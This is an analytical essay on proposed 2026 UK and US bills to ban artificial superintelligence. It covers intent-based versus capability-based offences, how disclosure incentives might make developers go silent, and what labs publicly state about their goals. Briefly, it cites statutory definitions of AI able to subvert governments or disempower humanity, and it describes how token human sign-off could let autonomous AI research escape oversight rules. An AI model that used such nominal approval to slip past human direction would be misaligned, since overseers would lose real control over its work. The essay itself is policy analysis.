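# How intent-based superintelligence bans affect what AI developers say and disclose

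## What an intent-based superintelligence ban prohibits

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a still-theoretical form of AI that would far exceed human ability across most domains. Many AI researchers warn that nobody knows how to control such a system. Since 2025, a campaign to outlaw it has moved from open letters to draft statutes, and in September 2026 legislators put forward one in the UK Parliament and another in the US Congress.

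Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so there is no finished system to show a court as proof that a developer broke a ban on it. A law can instead make guilt depend, wholly or partly, on what the developer was trying to build. A company's own account of its goals, in a charter, an interview or an internal memo, then becomes possible evidence against it. One objection is that companies would respond by calling their goal something other than "superintelligence" and publishing less, and that the law would do the most harm to those that had spoken openly. The strength of this objection depends partly on what the proposed laws prohibit.

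The best-known call for a ban came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Hardin (2026) gives the one-sentence text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and strong public support. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories range from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

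Legislation has to specify who would be guilty and at what stage of the work, which a one-sentence statement can leave open. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed a UK law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", with a regulator to monitor development. Whether a company is pursuing superintelligence depends on its aims. It can pursue superintelligence without ever achieving it, and two companies doing identical work can differ in whether they are pursuing it.

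Under an intent-based ban, guilt depends at least partly on what the developer was trying to build, while under a capability-based ban it depends on what the system can do, regardless of intent. Suppose that two companies train the same model on the same chips. Northern Labs has told its investors that it is building superintelligence, while Southern Labs calls its project an office assistant. Under a purely capability-based ban, both companies are in breach if the model exceeds the capability limit, and neither is if it doesn't. A purely intent-based ban could apply to Northern Labs from the day training starts and might never apply to Southern Labs. The two bills of 2026 both mix these approaches, in different proportions.

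### Intention, recklessness and how courts find them

For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must prove both conduct, such as taking someone's property, and a state of mind, called the mental element, such as intending to keep the property for good. Intention is different from motive. Someone who steals to feed a neighbor still intends to steal, and the good motive matters mainly at sentencing.

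In the simplest case, a person intends a result by aiming at it. Since the House of Lords decided *R v Woollin* in 1998, English juries may also find intention where the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Recklessness is a lower standard, which means taking a serious risk that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have taken. It does not require wanting the bad outcome.

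Nobody can observe a state of mind directly, so courts infer it. Section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 requires English courts to decide what a defendant intended or foresaw from all the evidence. In drug cases, for example, prosecutors try to prove that a defendant meant to sell by pointing to what he said, such as text messages offering the drugs, and to what he did, such as keeping scales, small bags and unexplained cash. Either kind of evidence can make up for a lack of the other.

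Evidence of an AI developer's intent would include its founding documents, investor presentations, job advertisements and emails, as well as what it trained a model to do and which results it rewarded. A company has no mind, so courts look to the intent of the people who run it. A chief executive's remark about the company's goal therefore matters more than the same remark from a junior engineer.

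### The UK bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence as an extinction risk, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published the proposed text on September 7, 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill the next day.

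The most detailed version is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026 or earlier. Its clause numbers may differ from those in Parliament's version, but the central definition seems nearly identical. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quoted the definition in September with only one word different from the draft ("capability" instead of "capabilities").

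That definition, in clause 3, covers any AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It has little to do with intelligence as such and does not compare the system's abilities with a human's. A system that outperformed every scientist at chemistry and mathematics would fall outside the definition if it could do none of these things to those authorities, while a much narrower system with extraordinary skill at breaking into government networks might fall within it.

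Under Clause 7, a person commits the development offense if they "intentionally engage in activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of," an ASI system. They also commit it if they engage in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of developing such a system or facilitating its development.

Purpose matters most for the intentional offense. A prosecutor might win without proving that the defendant sought a system of the kind described in clause 3, as a literal reading of the offense would require. Under clause 7(2), work designed to improve certain precursors (the bill's term for a resource, AI skill or research objective that it treats as a step toward ASI) already counts as facilitating ASI, so proving that more modest aim might be enough. This makes the prosecutor's task easier, because few companies describe their product as something that could overpower the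 army.

Clause 7(3) removes some defenses that developers would naturally raise. A defendant accused of the intentional offense can't rely on the argument that the work was meant to produce benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was an adjunct to research for other purposes. A company that wants superintelligence in order to cure cancer still has the prohibited intention. Because a link to other research is no defense, the clause also limits what a developer could gain from relabeling, which means describing the same work under a different name or purpose. If a prosecutor can show that superintelligence was one of the project's aims, a respectable main purpose doesn't excuse it. The prosecutor still has to show that aim, however, and the label may make this harder.

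The reckless offense requires no such aim. Under Clause 8, there must have been a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop or facilitate an ASI system. The person must also have either failed to give that risk due consideration or gone ahead despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. The court presumes that the risk was substantial if the work materially improved one of the listed AI skills, such as hacking. If the person breached the government's prescribed precautions at the time of the offense, and the breach was materially connected to the risk, that can be enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The court must also weigh any extra precautions, how foreseeable the risk was, and any failure to act on warnings.

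Clause 8 sets a broader test of recklessness than English criminal law ordinarily uses. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, recklessness has generally required that the defendant was aware of the risk. Under clause 8, a developer who never considered the risk can also be reckless, so keeping the subject out of meetings would not protect it. But studying the danger closely can also increase a developer's legal risk, because the clause compares its conduct with that of a reasonable person with the "same knowledge", and its own research is the easiest way to prove what it knew.

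Under clause 17, an individual faces up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. If the offense continues, the court may add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of £10 billion would therefore face a maximum fine of £1 billion, plus nearly £1.4 million for each further day. The court must also order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of relevant model weights (the numbers that a trained model consists of), data, code and hardware.

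These maximums are the same for the intentional and the reckless offense. A sentencing judge must consider factors that include the offender's role and seniority, the steps taken to reduce the risk, and cooperation with the authorities. Intention is not a listed factor, although a judge would probably give it weight anyway. So a prosecutor with a strong case on recklessness would not need to prove what the company intended, and a company that had removed every mention of superintelligence from its website could still be prosecuted. The bill is only partly intent-based, and anyone raising the objection about silence has to account for that.

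Under clause 22, anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offense, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is treated as having committed it too. Purpose matters again for individuals, who have a defense if they show that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, that they could not reasonably have known what they were involved in, and that they took all reasonable steps to stay out of it. An engineer who says "I thought we were making a coding tool" has met only the first condition, and an all-staff email about the road to superintelligence could prevent them from meeting the second.

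The bill's prospects are poor. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill of their own. Its second reading was set for November 13, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government said the bill was not the right approach, but that it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Bills without government support very rarely become law. The text matters more as a template, since Pinsent Masons noted that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

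### The US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Its definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) starts from capability, and the stated threshold rose between those dates. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines ASI as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The September 23 press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance across most domains. In both versions, a system also counts as ASI if it is capable of disempowering humanity.

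The change is substantial because many people would argue that current AI systems already match humans across a broad range of tasks, but far fewer would claim that they exceed humans across most domains.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment. The bill would separately prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons.

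Under its definition alone, the bill would be a capability-based ban, and the developer's aims would not matter. The penalties make intent relevant because they apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. For a criminal attempt, American courts ordinarily require that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it. If the bill follows that rule, a prosecutor could charge a company years before its model outperformed anyone at any task, but would have to prove what the company was trying to build. The word "circumvent" also suggests intent, since it is hard to circumvent a rule by accident.

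The standard seems to be lower for completed violations. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, could face up to 20 years in prison if they "recklessly" violate the law. Whether an attempt requires full intention depends on statutory wording that the summary and the press release don't reproduce. Companies could lose their authorization to operate, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

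The bill has support from some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind but is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It was still in committee in the fall of 2026, according to Tom's Guide.

### Why a statement is evidence and not the offense

Judging by the UK draft and summaries of the American bill, neither bill makes it a crime to announce that one is building superintelligence. The UK offense requires a person to "engage in activities", so a chief executive who publicly promised superintelligence by 2030 but had no laboratory would commit no offense under clause 7. The closest the draft comes to a speech offense is a concealment clause on giving false information to the authorities.

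Statements matter as evidence about the work. "We are building superintelligence" is evidence of intention. "Our next model could lead to superintelligence" is evidence of recklessness, because it shows that the speaker knew of the risk. A company that has described the same narrow goal for years, in private and in public, can cite that record in its defense, and a jury may or may not believe it depending on the other evidence.

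A company that uses the word "superintelligence" is not automatically admitting to the prohibited aim, because people use the word loosely. In September 2026 President Trump said that he would call AI "superintelligence" from now on because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", as Roll Call quoted him. A company that did the same when describing its customer service software would not be admitting to anything. A company that used the word seriously might mean what the Future of Life Institute means by it, a system better than all humans at most cognitive tasks. That is close to the American definition of September 23, so using the word could be close to an admission under the US bill. It is very different from the definition in clause 3 of the UK draft, so a UK prosecutor would need more evidence to connect the company's "superintelligence" with a system that could overcome the police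 and the armed forces, unless the case rested on precursors.

Developers who discuss the dangers of superintelligence are the most likely to have supplied that connection. If a company has published both its goal of building superintelligence and a warning that superintelligence could escape the control of governments, a prosecutor can cite the company's own statements for both points. With a competitor that has the same goal but never discussed the risk, the prosecutor would have to find evidence of the risk elsewhere.

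## When legal risk makes a developer stop stating its aim

A developer can't withdraw what it said before a ban, but it can choose what to say afterwards. Talking openly about superintelligence presumably benefits the developer in some way, but under an intent-based ban it would also make a conviction more likely. The objection that such a ban would make developers go silent depends on how often that risk would outweigh the benefit.

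### The cost of one more statement

Let B be what a developer gains by stating its aim. It might attract researchers who want to work on superintelligence, raise capital from investors who want to fund it, and gain influence over how governments think about it. Let L be what the developer loses if a court convicts it, and let Δp be the rise in the probability of conviction that the statement causes. A developer that cares only about expected money will keep stating its aim as long as

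B > Δp × L

Suppose a company has a turnover of £20 billion, and stating its aim is worth £600 million to it. The maximum fine under the UK bill is 10% of turnover, or £2 billion for this company. The company stops stating its aim once doing so would raise its chance of conviction by more than 30 percentage points, because 30% of £2 billion is £600 million. If its lawyers think the statement would raise the chance from 20% to 40%, the expected cost is £400 million and the company continues to state its aim. If they think the chance would rise from 20% to 60%, the expected cost is £800 million and it stops.

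The legal risk of stating an aim depends on how much the statement raises the chance of conviction. Suppose prosecutors already have training records and test results that give them an 85% chance of a conviction. A public declaration can add at most 15 percentage points, or £300 million in expected fines. The expected fine is already £1.7 billion, so the company has a strong reason to stop the work but little reason to stop describing it. Silence reduces the risk most when there is little other evidence, as would be the case early in a project, when the chips and the half-trained model could serve many purposes.

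Δp therefore depends on the charge. Under the US bill, a stated aim could greatly strengthen a charge of attempt but add much less to a charge over a finished system. Under the UK bill, the reckless offense carries the same penalties as the intentional one, and the evidence for recklessness, such as a model that has become much better at hacking, may not depend on the developer's aim. A developer gains less by hiding its aim when recklessness is easier to prove.

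Even a company with a decade of speeches about superintelligence has a reason to stop giving them. The UK bill would come into force three months after it became law, and a company charged over later work could say that it had given up the goal when the law changed. A new speech would undermine that defense in a way that the older ones would not.

The £2 billion fine probably understates L. ControlAI's draft also allows daily fines for a continuing offense, which for this company could reach £2.7 million a day, or about £1 billion over a year. That would raise L to £3 billion, and the company would stop stating its aim at a Δp of 0.2. If it would also forfeit models and hardware worth £3 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.1. Under the "corporate death penalty" in the summary by Sanders and Casar, a company could lose its entire value. If the company is worth $100 billion and stating its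 aim is worth $1 billion, it should stop stating its aim when Δp is above 0.01. These figures all assume the maximum penalty, so companies that expect courts to be more lenient will tolerate a larger Δp.

A statement can also harm a developer that is never convicted. Under clause 26 of the UK draft, the Home Secretary could suspend a company's activity if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law, or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to ASI. A chief executive's announcement that the company aims to build ASI would do much to support that belief. Under clause 12, designated suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of what each customer was using it for, as far as they knew, and show it to the government on request. Any supplier would have to report a suspected offense. A developer would therefore have a reason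 to say less even to the company that rents it chips.

B is harder to estimate. According to ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all publicly stated that they are building superintelligence. Since no ban is in force, this shows only that they expect some benefit from saying so, not how large it is. Openness already hurts them politically. In Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders uses AI company leaders' own warnings in his case for the ban, arguing that if they acknowledge that they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced.

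A ban would probably reduce B as well. Many investors willing to fund a race to superintelligence would refuse to fund a crime, and a recruit who heard the goal at a job interview would find it hard to claim later that they couldn't have known. If the benefit in the first example fell from £600 million to £200 million and the fine stayed the same, the company would stop stating its aim at a Δp of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

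A developer can weigh the legal risk of stating its aim against the benefit separately for each audience. Prosecutors can find a public speech in minutes, but they might never see an internal memo. The memo may also be more useful to the company, because it is hard for hundreds of engineers to work toward a goal they haven't been told. The developer would therefore probably stop stating its aim in public first, and might never stop stating it in some internal documents.

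### Why executives may silence the company sooner

The company pays the fine, but the executives who decide what it says could go to prison. The maximum sentence is life under the UK bill and 20 years under the American one. Sanders and Casar compare the American penalty to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Suppose that the chief executive in the first example owns 1% of the company. Her share of the £600 million benefit is £6 million, and a conviction of the company would cost her £20 million through her shares. Suppose also that she would pay £100 million to avoid the prison sentence. If the statement raises her own risk of conviction by as much as the company's, she will want to stop making it once Δp exceeds 0.05 (£6 million divided by £120 million). The other shareholders would want her to continue until Δp reached 0.3. At a Δp of 0.15, the statement gives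 the company an expected net gain of £300 million and the chief executive an expected net loss of £12 million.

Her own Δp might be higher than the company's, because her words are direct evidence of her state of mind. The company could pay her a bonus for taking the risk, but if the board recorded its reasons, that record would be more evidence.

Other senior people would weigh a similar risk, since the UK draft treats anyone partly responsible for an offense as having committed it. Several of them usually review a speech draft, and one nervous lawyer may be enough to get a sentence cut. Some founders would resist such cuts, though. A founder who believes that building superintelligence is the most important work in history, and whose reputation depends on saying so, might accept a legal risk that the company's shareholders would not.

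### What the remaining statements reveal

Suppose six of ten AI labs are pursuing ASI. Before the ban, five of the six say so. The other five labs are silent, and one of them is pursuing ASI, so a silent lab has a 1 in 5 chance of being a pursuer. After the ban, only one lab still states the aim. Nine labs are now silent, and five of them are pursuing ASI, so the chance rises to 5 in 9.

A lab's statement that it is pursuing ASI is as strong evidence after the ban as before, because only labs that are pursuing ASI say so. But such statements now identify one pursuer instead of five. Silence has also become much weaker evidence that a lab is not pursuing ASI. Labs without that aim are always silent, and the share of pursuers that are silent has risen from one in six to five in six, so the two groups now look almost the same.

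This makes more work for the government. Suppose an inspector visits the silent labs in random order and always recognizes a pursuer. Before the ban, the inspector needs an average of three visits to find the one hidden pursuer. After the ban, finding all five takes an average of more than eight visits.

The example leaves out the main purpose of a ban, which is to make labs stop pursuing ASI. Suppose that two of the four labs that went quiet have also abandoned ASI. Only three of the nine silent labs would then be pursuing it, and the ban would have partly worked. But the government can't tell which two have stopped, because all four have removed the same word from their websites. A minister who counted this as compliance would be wrong about half of them.

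### Why silence might not give a developer away

Outsiders could respond by treating silence as suspicious. If everyone assumed that a silent lab had something to hide, innocent labs would rush to clear themselves, and silence would no longer protect the guilty ones. Two economists published the best-known version of this argument in 1981.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label a box or leave it blank, but may not lie. If a label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a blank box is empty. Each seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number, even when it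 is low. Economists call this unraveling. The sellers with the fullest boxes label them first, which lowers the average content of the boxes still blank, so the sellers with the next fullest boxes label theirs too, and so on.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is very unfavorable, so in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. Milgrom suggests that games of this kind could also model regulatory decisions and courtroom battles.

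Under a ban, a lab that isn't pursuing ASI would want the regulator to know it. Labs with nothing to hide would therefore open their records first. A lab with one borderline project would then open its own, to avoid being grouped with the labs that hadn't. Eventually only the labs committed to pursuing ASI would stay silent, and everyone would know why. In the ten-lab example, the four innocent labs would clear themselves, and the government could identify the other six.

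The argument depends on disclosures being truthful, easy to make and easy to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify. "We are not trying to build superintelligence" is closer to the doctor's claim, because a lab can show an inspector what it has trained but can't easily show that it lacks that aim. A lab that is trying to build superintelligence can also make the same claim.

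Grossman's solution for some hard-to-check qualities is a warranty. A seller who can't easily prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down. A developer could similarly agree in advance to a penalty if its model ever passed a certain capability threshold. That would help enforce a capability-based ban but reveal little about the developer's aim, since a developer can pass the threshold without meaning to or try to reach it and fail.

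Milgrom's buyer can treat missing information as bad news and refuse to pay, but a prosecutor has to prove guilt. English law lets juries hold some kinds of silence against a defendant, such as failing to mention under police questioning a fact that the defense later relies on, but they can't convict on that alone. A developer's failure to publish a mission statement is much weaker evidence than that. Investors and journalists, like the buyer, are free to be suspicious of it.

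Later economists found two further reasons why unraveling can stop. The first is that disclosure may be costly. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, a manager reveals information only if it is good enough to pass a threshold. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, attributes this result to the cost of disclosure, and Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure: A Note*, explains that the threshold rises with that cost.

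Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and certifying its label costs as much as ten apples. Sellers with fewer than about 20 apples then leave their boxes blank, and buyers pay for ten apples, the average in a blank box. A seller with 15 apples would have only five apples' worth left after paying for the label, so he leaves his box blank and receives ten.

A lab can appeal to recruits and investors who want superintelligence by announcing that it is building it, and without a ban it would gladly do so. Under a ban, the announcement adds an expected legal penalty of Δp × L. Labs keep making the announcement if it is worth more to them than this penalty, and otherwise stop. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. A lab's aim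 becomes proprietary in this sense when the expected penalty exceeds the benefit of stating it.

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the manager discloses, but the legal risk under a ban would fall mainly on disclosing prohibited aims. A company that makes office software could state its goal with almost no legal risk, so developers pursuing superintelligence would stand out if they said nothing. They would do better to state a harmless goal. The 1981 models rule this out by assuming that nobody lies, but some developers wouldn't need to lie, because a lab that wants superintelligence may also want to sell office software.

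The second reason is that outsiders may not know whether there is anything to disclose. Milgrom assumes the buyer can detect when the salesman is hiding something, and he doesn't explore the case where the buyer can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analyzes managers whose information would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Shareholders can't be sure that a silent manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

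Suppose that labels are free again, but half of the sellers haven't counted their apples and buyers can't tell which half. Buyers will pay for about 41 apples in a blank box, so sellers who know they have fewer leave their boxes blank. The sellers who haven't counted have an innocent reason for a blank box, and this protects the sellers who are hiding a low count. If only a tenth of sellers haven't counted, the protection is weaker, and among those who have counted, only sellers with fewer than about 24 apples leave their boxes blank.

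Under a ban, Verrecchia's model explains why a developer would stop stating its aim even though the statement still attracted recruits and money, and Dye's explains why outsiders couldn't conclude much from the silence. Most companies that use or build AI have no plan for superintelligence and no reason to mention it, so a developer that pursued it but stopped saying so would look like many others.

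The protection would depend on how much the government could find out for itself. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Inspections could have a similar effect on AI developers. Under clause 25 of the UK draft, inspectors could demand documents and explanations and test a company's systems. They wouldn't first need to suspect an offense if the company was under certain monitoring duties. But they would need time to read what they collected. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, which allows the salesman to report the most favorable ones.

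### Earlier versions of the objection

A limited search found no published version of this objection to superintelligence bans, though two posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risks, come close to parts of it. This section therefore reconstructs the argument from the two bills and from evidence on other laws, and supporters of a ban have had no published version to answer.

TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) considers a ban on research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as systems more capable in general than humanity. TsviBT sees the ban's discouraging effect as an advantage, because researchers want to publish their ideas and feel that society approves of their work. Making the research illegal would therefore slow it down even if people could evade the ban. The post also notes that a phrase such as "generalist scientist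 tool-AI" would give developers some "plausible deniability".

On this view, some of the silence is a benefit, because researchers who can't discuss superintelligence openly will find it harder to recruit colleagues and build on each other's work, and fewer may enter the field. The objection is weaker if the goal is hard to pursue in secret than if the ban makes companies hide it without slowing them down.

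A technology lawyer raised a different worry in 2025, in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. She argues that companies' in-house lawyers would look for gray areas in a vaguely worded ban and advise their employers how to get around it, much as multinationals avoid tax without breaking the law. She proposes strict liability, which would make a developer liable for building a system with certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the developer intended. The post and the comments below it cover definitions and evasion, but not whether companies would disclose less.

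Strict liability would nevertheless remove much of a developer's incentive to stop stating its aim. If the prosecutor didn't have to prove an aim, stating one would barely change the chance of conviction. The statement could still attract an inspector's attention, though. The government would also have to wait until there was a system to test or some other measurable step to punish.

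## What AI developers now disclose that could be used against them

Leading AI developers already publish a lot that a prosecutor could use under an intent-based ban. Several name superintelligence as their goal. They also publish target dates, test results and figures on how much of their research AI systems now do. Under the UK bill, these details could matter more than the word "superintelligence". Existing laws require developers to publish only some of this information, and developers could stop publishing the rest.

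### The words developers use for their goal

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, would have the most trouble hiding its aim. Its name includes the word "superintelligence", and its website describes it as a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It has no other product it could present as its real purpose.

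Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has stated the aim of developing superintelligence both privately and publicly. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) obtained an internal memo in which he announced Meta Superintelligence Labs and wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". A month later he used almost the same sentence in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Fortune published its story on the day of the announcement, so a developer that names its goal only in memos can't count on keeping it secret.

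Both sides could quote Zuckerberg's letter. He describes superintelligence as a personal assistant that would run on devices such as glasses and help people be better friends, which a defense lawyer could present as an ordinary consumer product. The other side could point out that he also reports "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and warns that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns.

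Microsoft has a superintelligence team too, but uses the word for something more limited. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, defines superintelligence in general as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. Microsoft's "humanist" version would be systems that mostly specialize in one domain and have limited autonomy. One example is medical diagnosis, where he reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while human doctors managed about 20% at best. A system that could only diagnose patients would not meet either bill's definition of ASI.

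Suleyman also describes humanist superintelligence as AI "designed to remain controllable". That wouldn't be a complete defense under the UK draft, because clause 3 depends on what a system can do. A system that always obeyed Microsoft might still be able to disable a government network.

Microsoft's later descriptions are more commercial. The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push* quotes a 2026 memo in which chief executive Satya Nadella tied the "superintelligence mission" to product impact, lower costs and business customers' needs, as well as to research breakthroughs. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes the work of the superintelligence team, which Ali Farhadi was leading by August, as building Microsoft's own advanced models and tuning them for specific industries. This shift came before either bill reached Parliament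 or Congress. If a ban had come into force in early 2026, an observer could easily have mistaken the shift for an attempt to hide the aim of building superintelligence.

OpenAI's vocabulary moved in the other direction. Its 2018 charter names artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its goal and defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". The word "superintelligence" might add little to a case under the US bill, because the charter's definition of AGI already comes close to the bill's later definition of artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human performance across most domains.

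Google DeepMind mostly writes about AGI, which it describes in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The first version of the US definition covered systems that "match or exceed" human capabilities, so stating that goal would have come close to admitting an intent to build superintelligence. The later version doesn't cover systems that only match humans. ControlAI includes Google DeepMind among the companies that have publicly stated that they are building superintelligence, but doesn't quote such a statement.

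Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was an ASI that could improve itself.

Anthropic avoids the word "superintelligence" more than most of its competitors do. ControlAI says that Anthropic uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a euphemism for it. The phrase comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who uses it to summarize his definition of "powerful AI". He prefers that term to "AGI", which he finds imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype. He defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

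Amodei wrote the essay almost two years before the bills, so he probably didn't choose the phrase to avoid a ban. He may still have wanted to sound less alarming, as ControlAI implies. But the phrase would do little to protect Anthropic in court, because a prosecutor could quote his definition instead. It describes AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and such AI would probably exceed human performance across most domains.

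Developers already use several names for overlapping goals, and they change them for commercial and political reasons. A new name alone is therefore poor evidence that a developer is hiding its aim. It would be stronger evidence if several developers dropped the word "superintelligence" within weeks of a ban taking effect while their budgets, staff and training runs stayed the same.

President Trump's decision to call all AI "superintelligence" makes the word even weaker evidence. The word usually refers to theoretical AI that would surpass even AGI, according to Roll Call. But when Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China in the race for superintelligence, he meant the technology that the two countries are developing now. If this habit spread, a developer could protect itself by using the word more often and more loosely, instead of dropping it. This would not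 help Safe Superintelligence much, because its website describes superintelligence as something still to be built.

### Automated research as a prohibited objective

A developer that stopped mentioning superintelligence could still state an aim that the UK bill prohibits. Clause 6 of ControlAI's draft defines an "ASI precursor accelerant" as a technological or scientific objective that, if achieved, would reasonably be expected to make ASI significantly more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary would specify these objectives in regulations, and the regulations must include automated AI research and development. This means using AI to build better AI, such as by choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, or designing chips. Many researchers consider this a likely route to superintelligence, because each generation of AI could speed up work on the next.

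Clause 14 makes it an offense to "intentionally engage in activities falling within the description" of an accelerant, with the same maximum penalties as for developing ASI. Clause 6 describes objectives rather than activities, so the wording is awkward, but the offense presumably covers work toward those objectives.

Clause 14 does not cover recklessness, so a prosecutor must prove the developer's objective. Without that proof, the prosecutor might still use the reckless offense in clause 7, but would lose the presumption of substantial risk unless the work had also improved a listed skill such as hacking. A developer's own statements would therefore probably help a prosecutor more under clause 14 than anywhere else in the bill.

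OpenAI published an objective of this kind in *Research acceleration* (2026), which set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier target, an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it measures what is happening rather than what Anthropic wants to happen. But a company that tracks this share and continues the work can hardly claim that the increase was an accident. Clause 6 covers AI that does research "to a substantial extent", and 26% would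 probably qualify.

The UK bill would apply to these companies only through their work in the UK. Under clause 38, a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organizational steps must take place there. The bill also covers anyone who directs that work from abroad, and the court may consider who set or approved the technical objectives. Google DeepMind would be the most exposed because its headquarters are in London. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices there, so a target that executives set in San Francisco could become evidence if staff in London worked toward it.

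### How human approval could change the description

OpenAI and Anthropic could both respond that people direct the research. Clause 6 applies only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage. If a person approves every material stage in advance, the work falls outside the definition, however much of it the AI does.

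Suppose an AI system at Northern Labs plans 40 experiments each morning, runs them during the day and uses the results to plan the next 40. A researcher reads a summary on Fridays. Southern Labs runs the same system on the same schedule, except that a researcher spends ten minutes each morning looking through the plans and clicking "approve", which allows 15 seconds per experiment. Northern Labs is probably pursuing automated research under clause 6, but on a literal reading Southern Labs isn't, and it can truthfully call its program human-directed.

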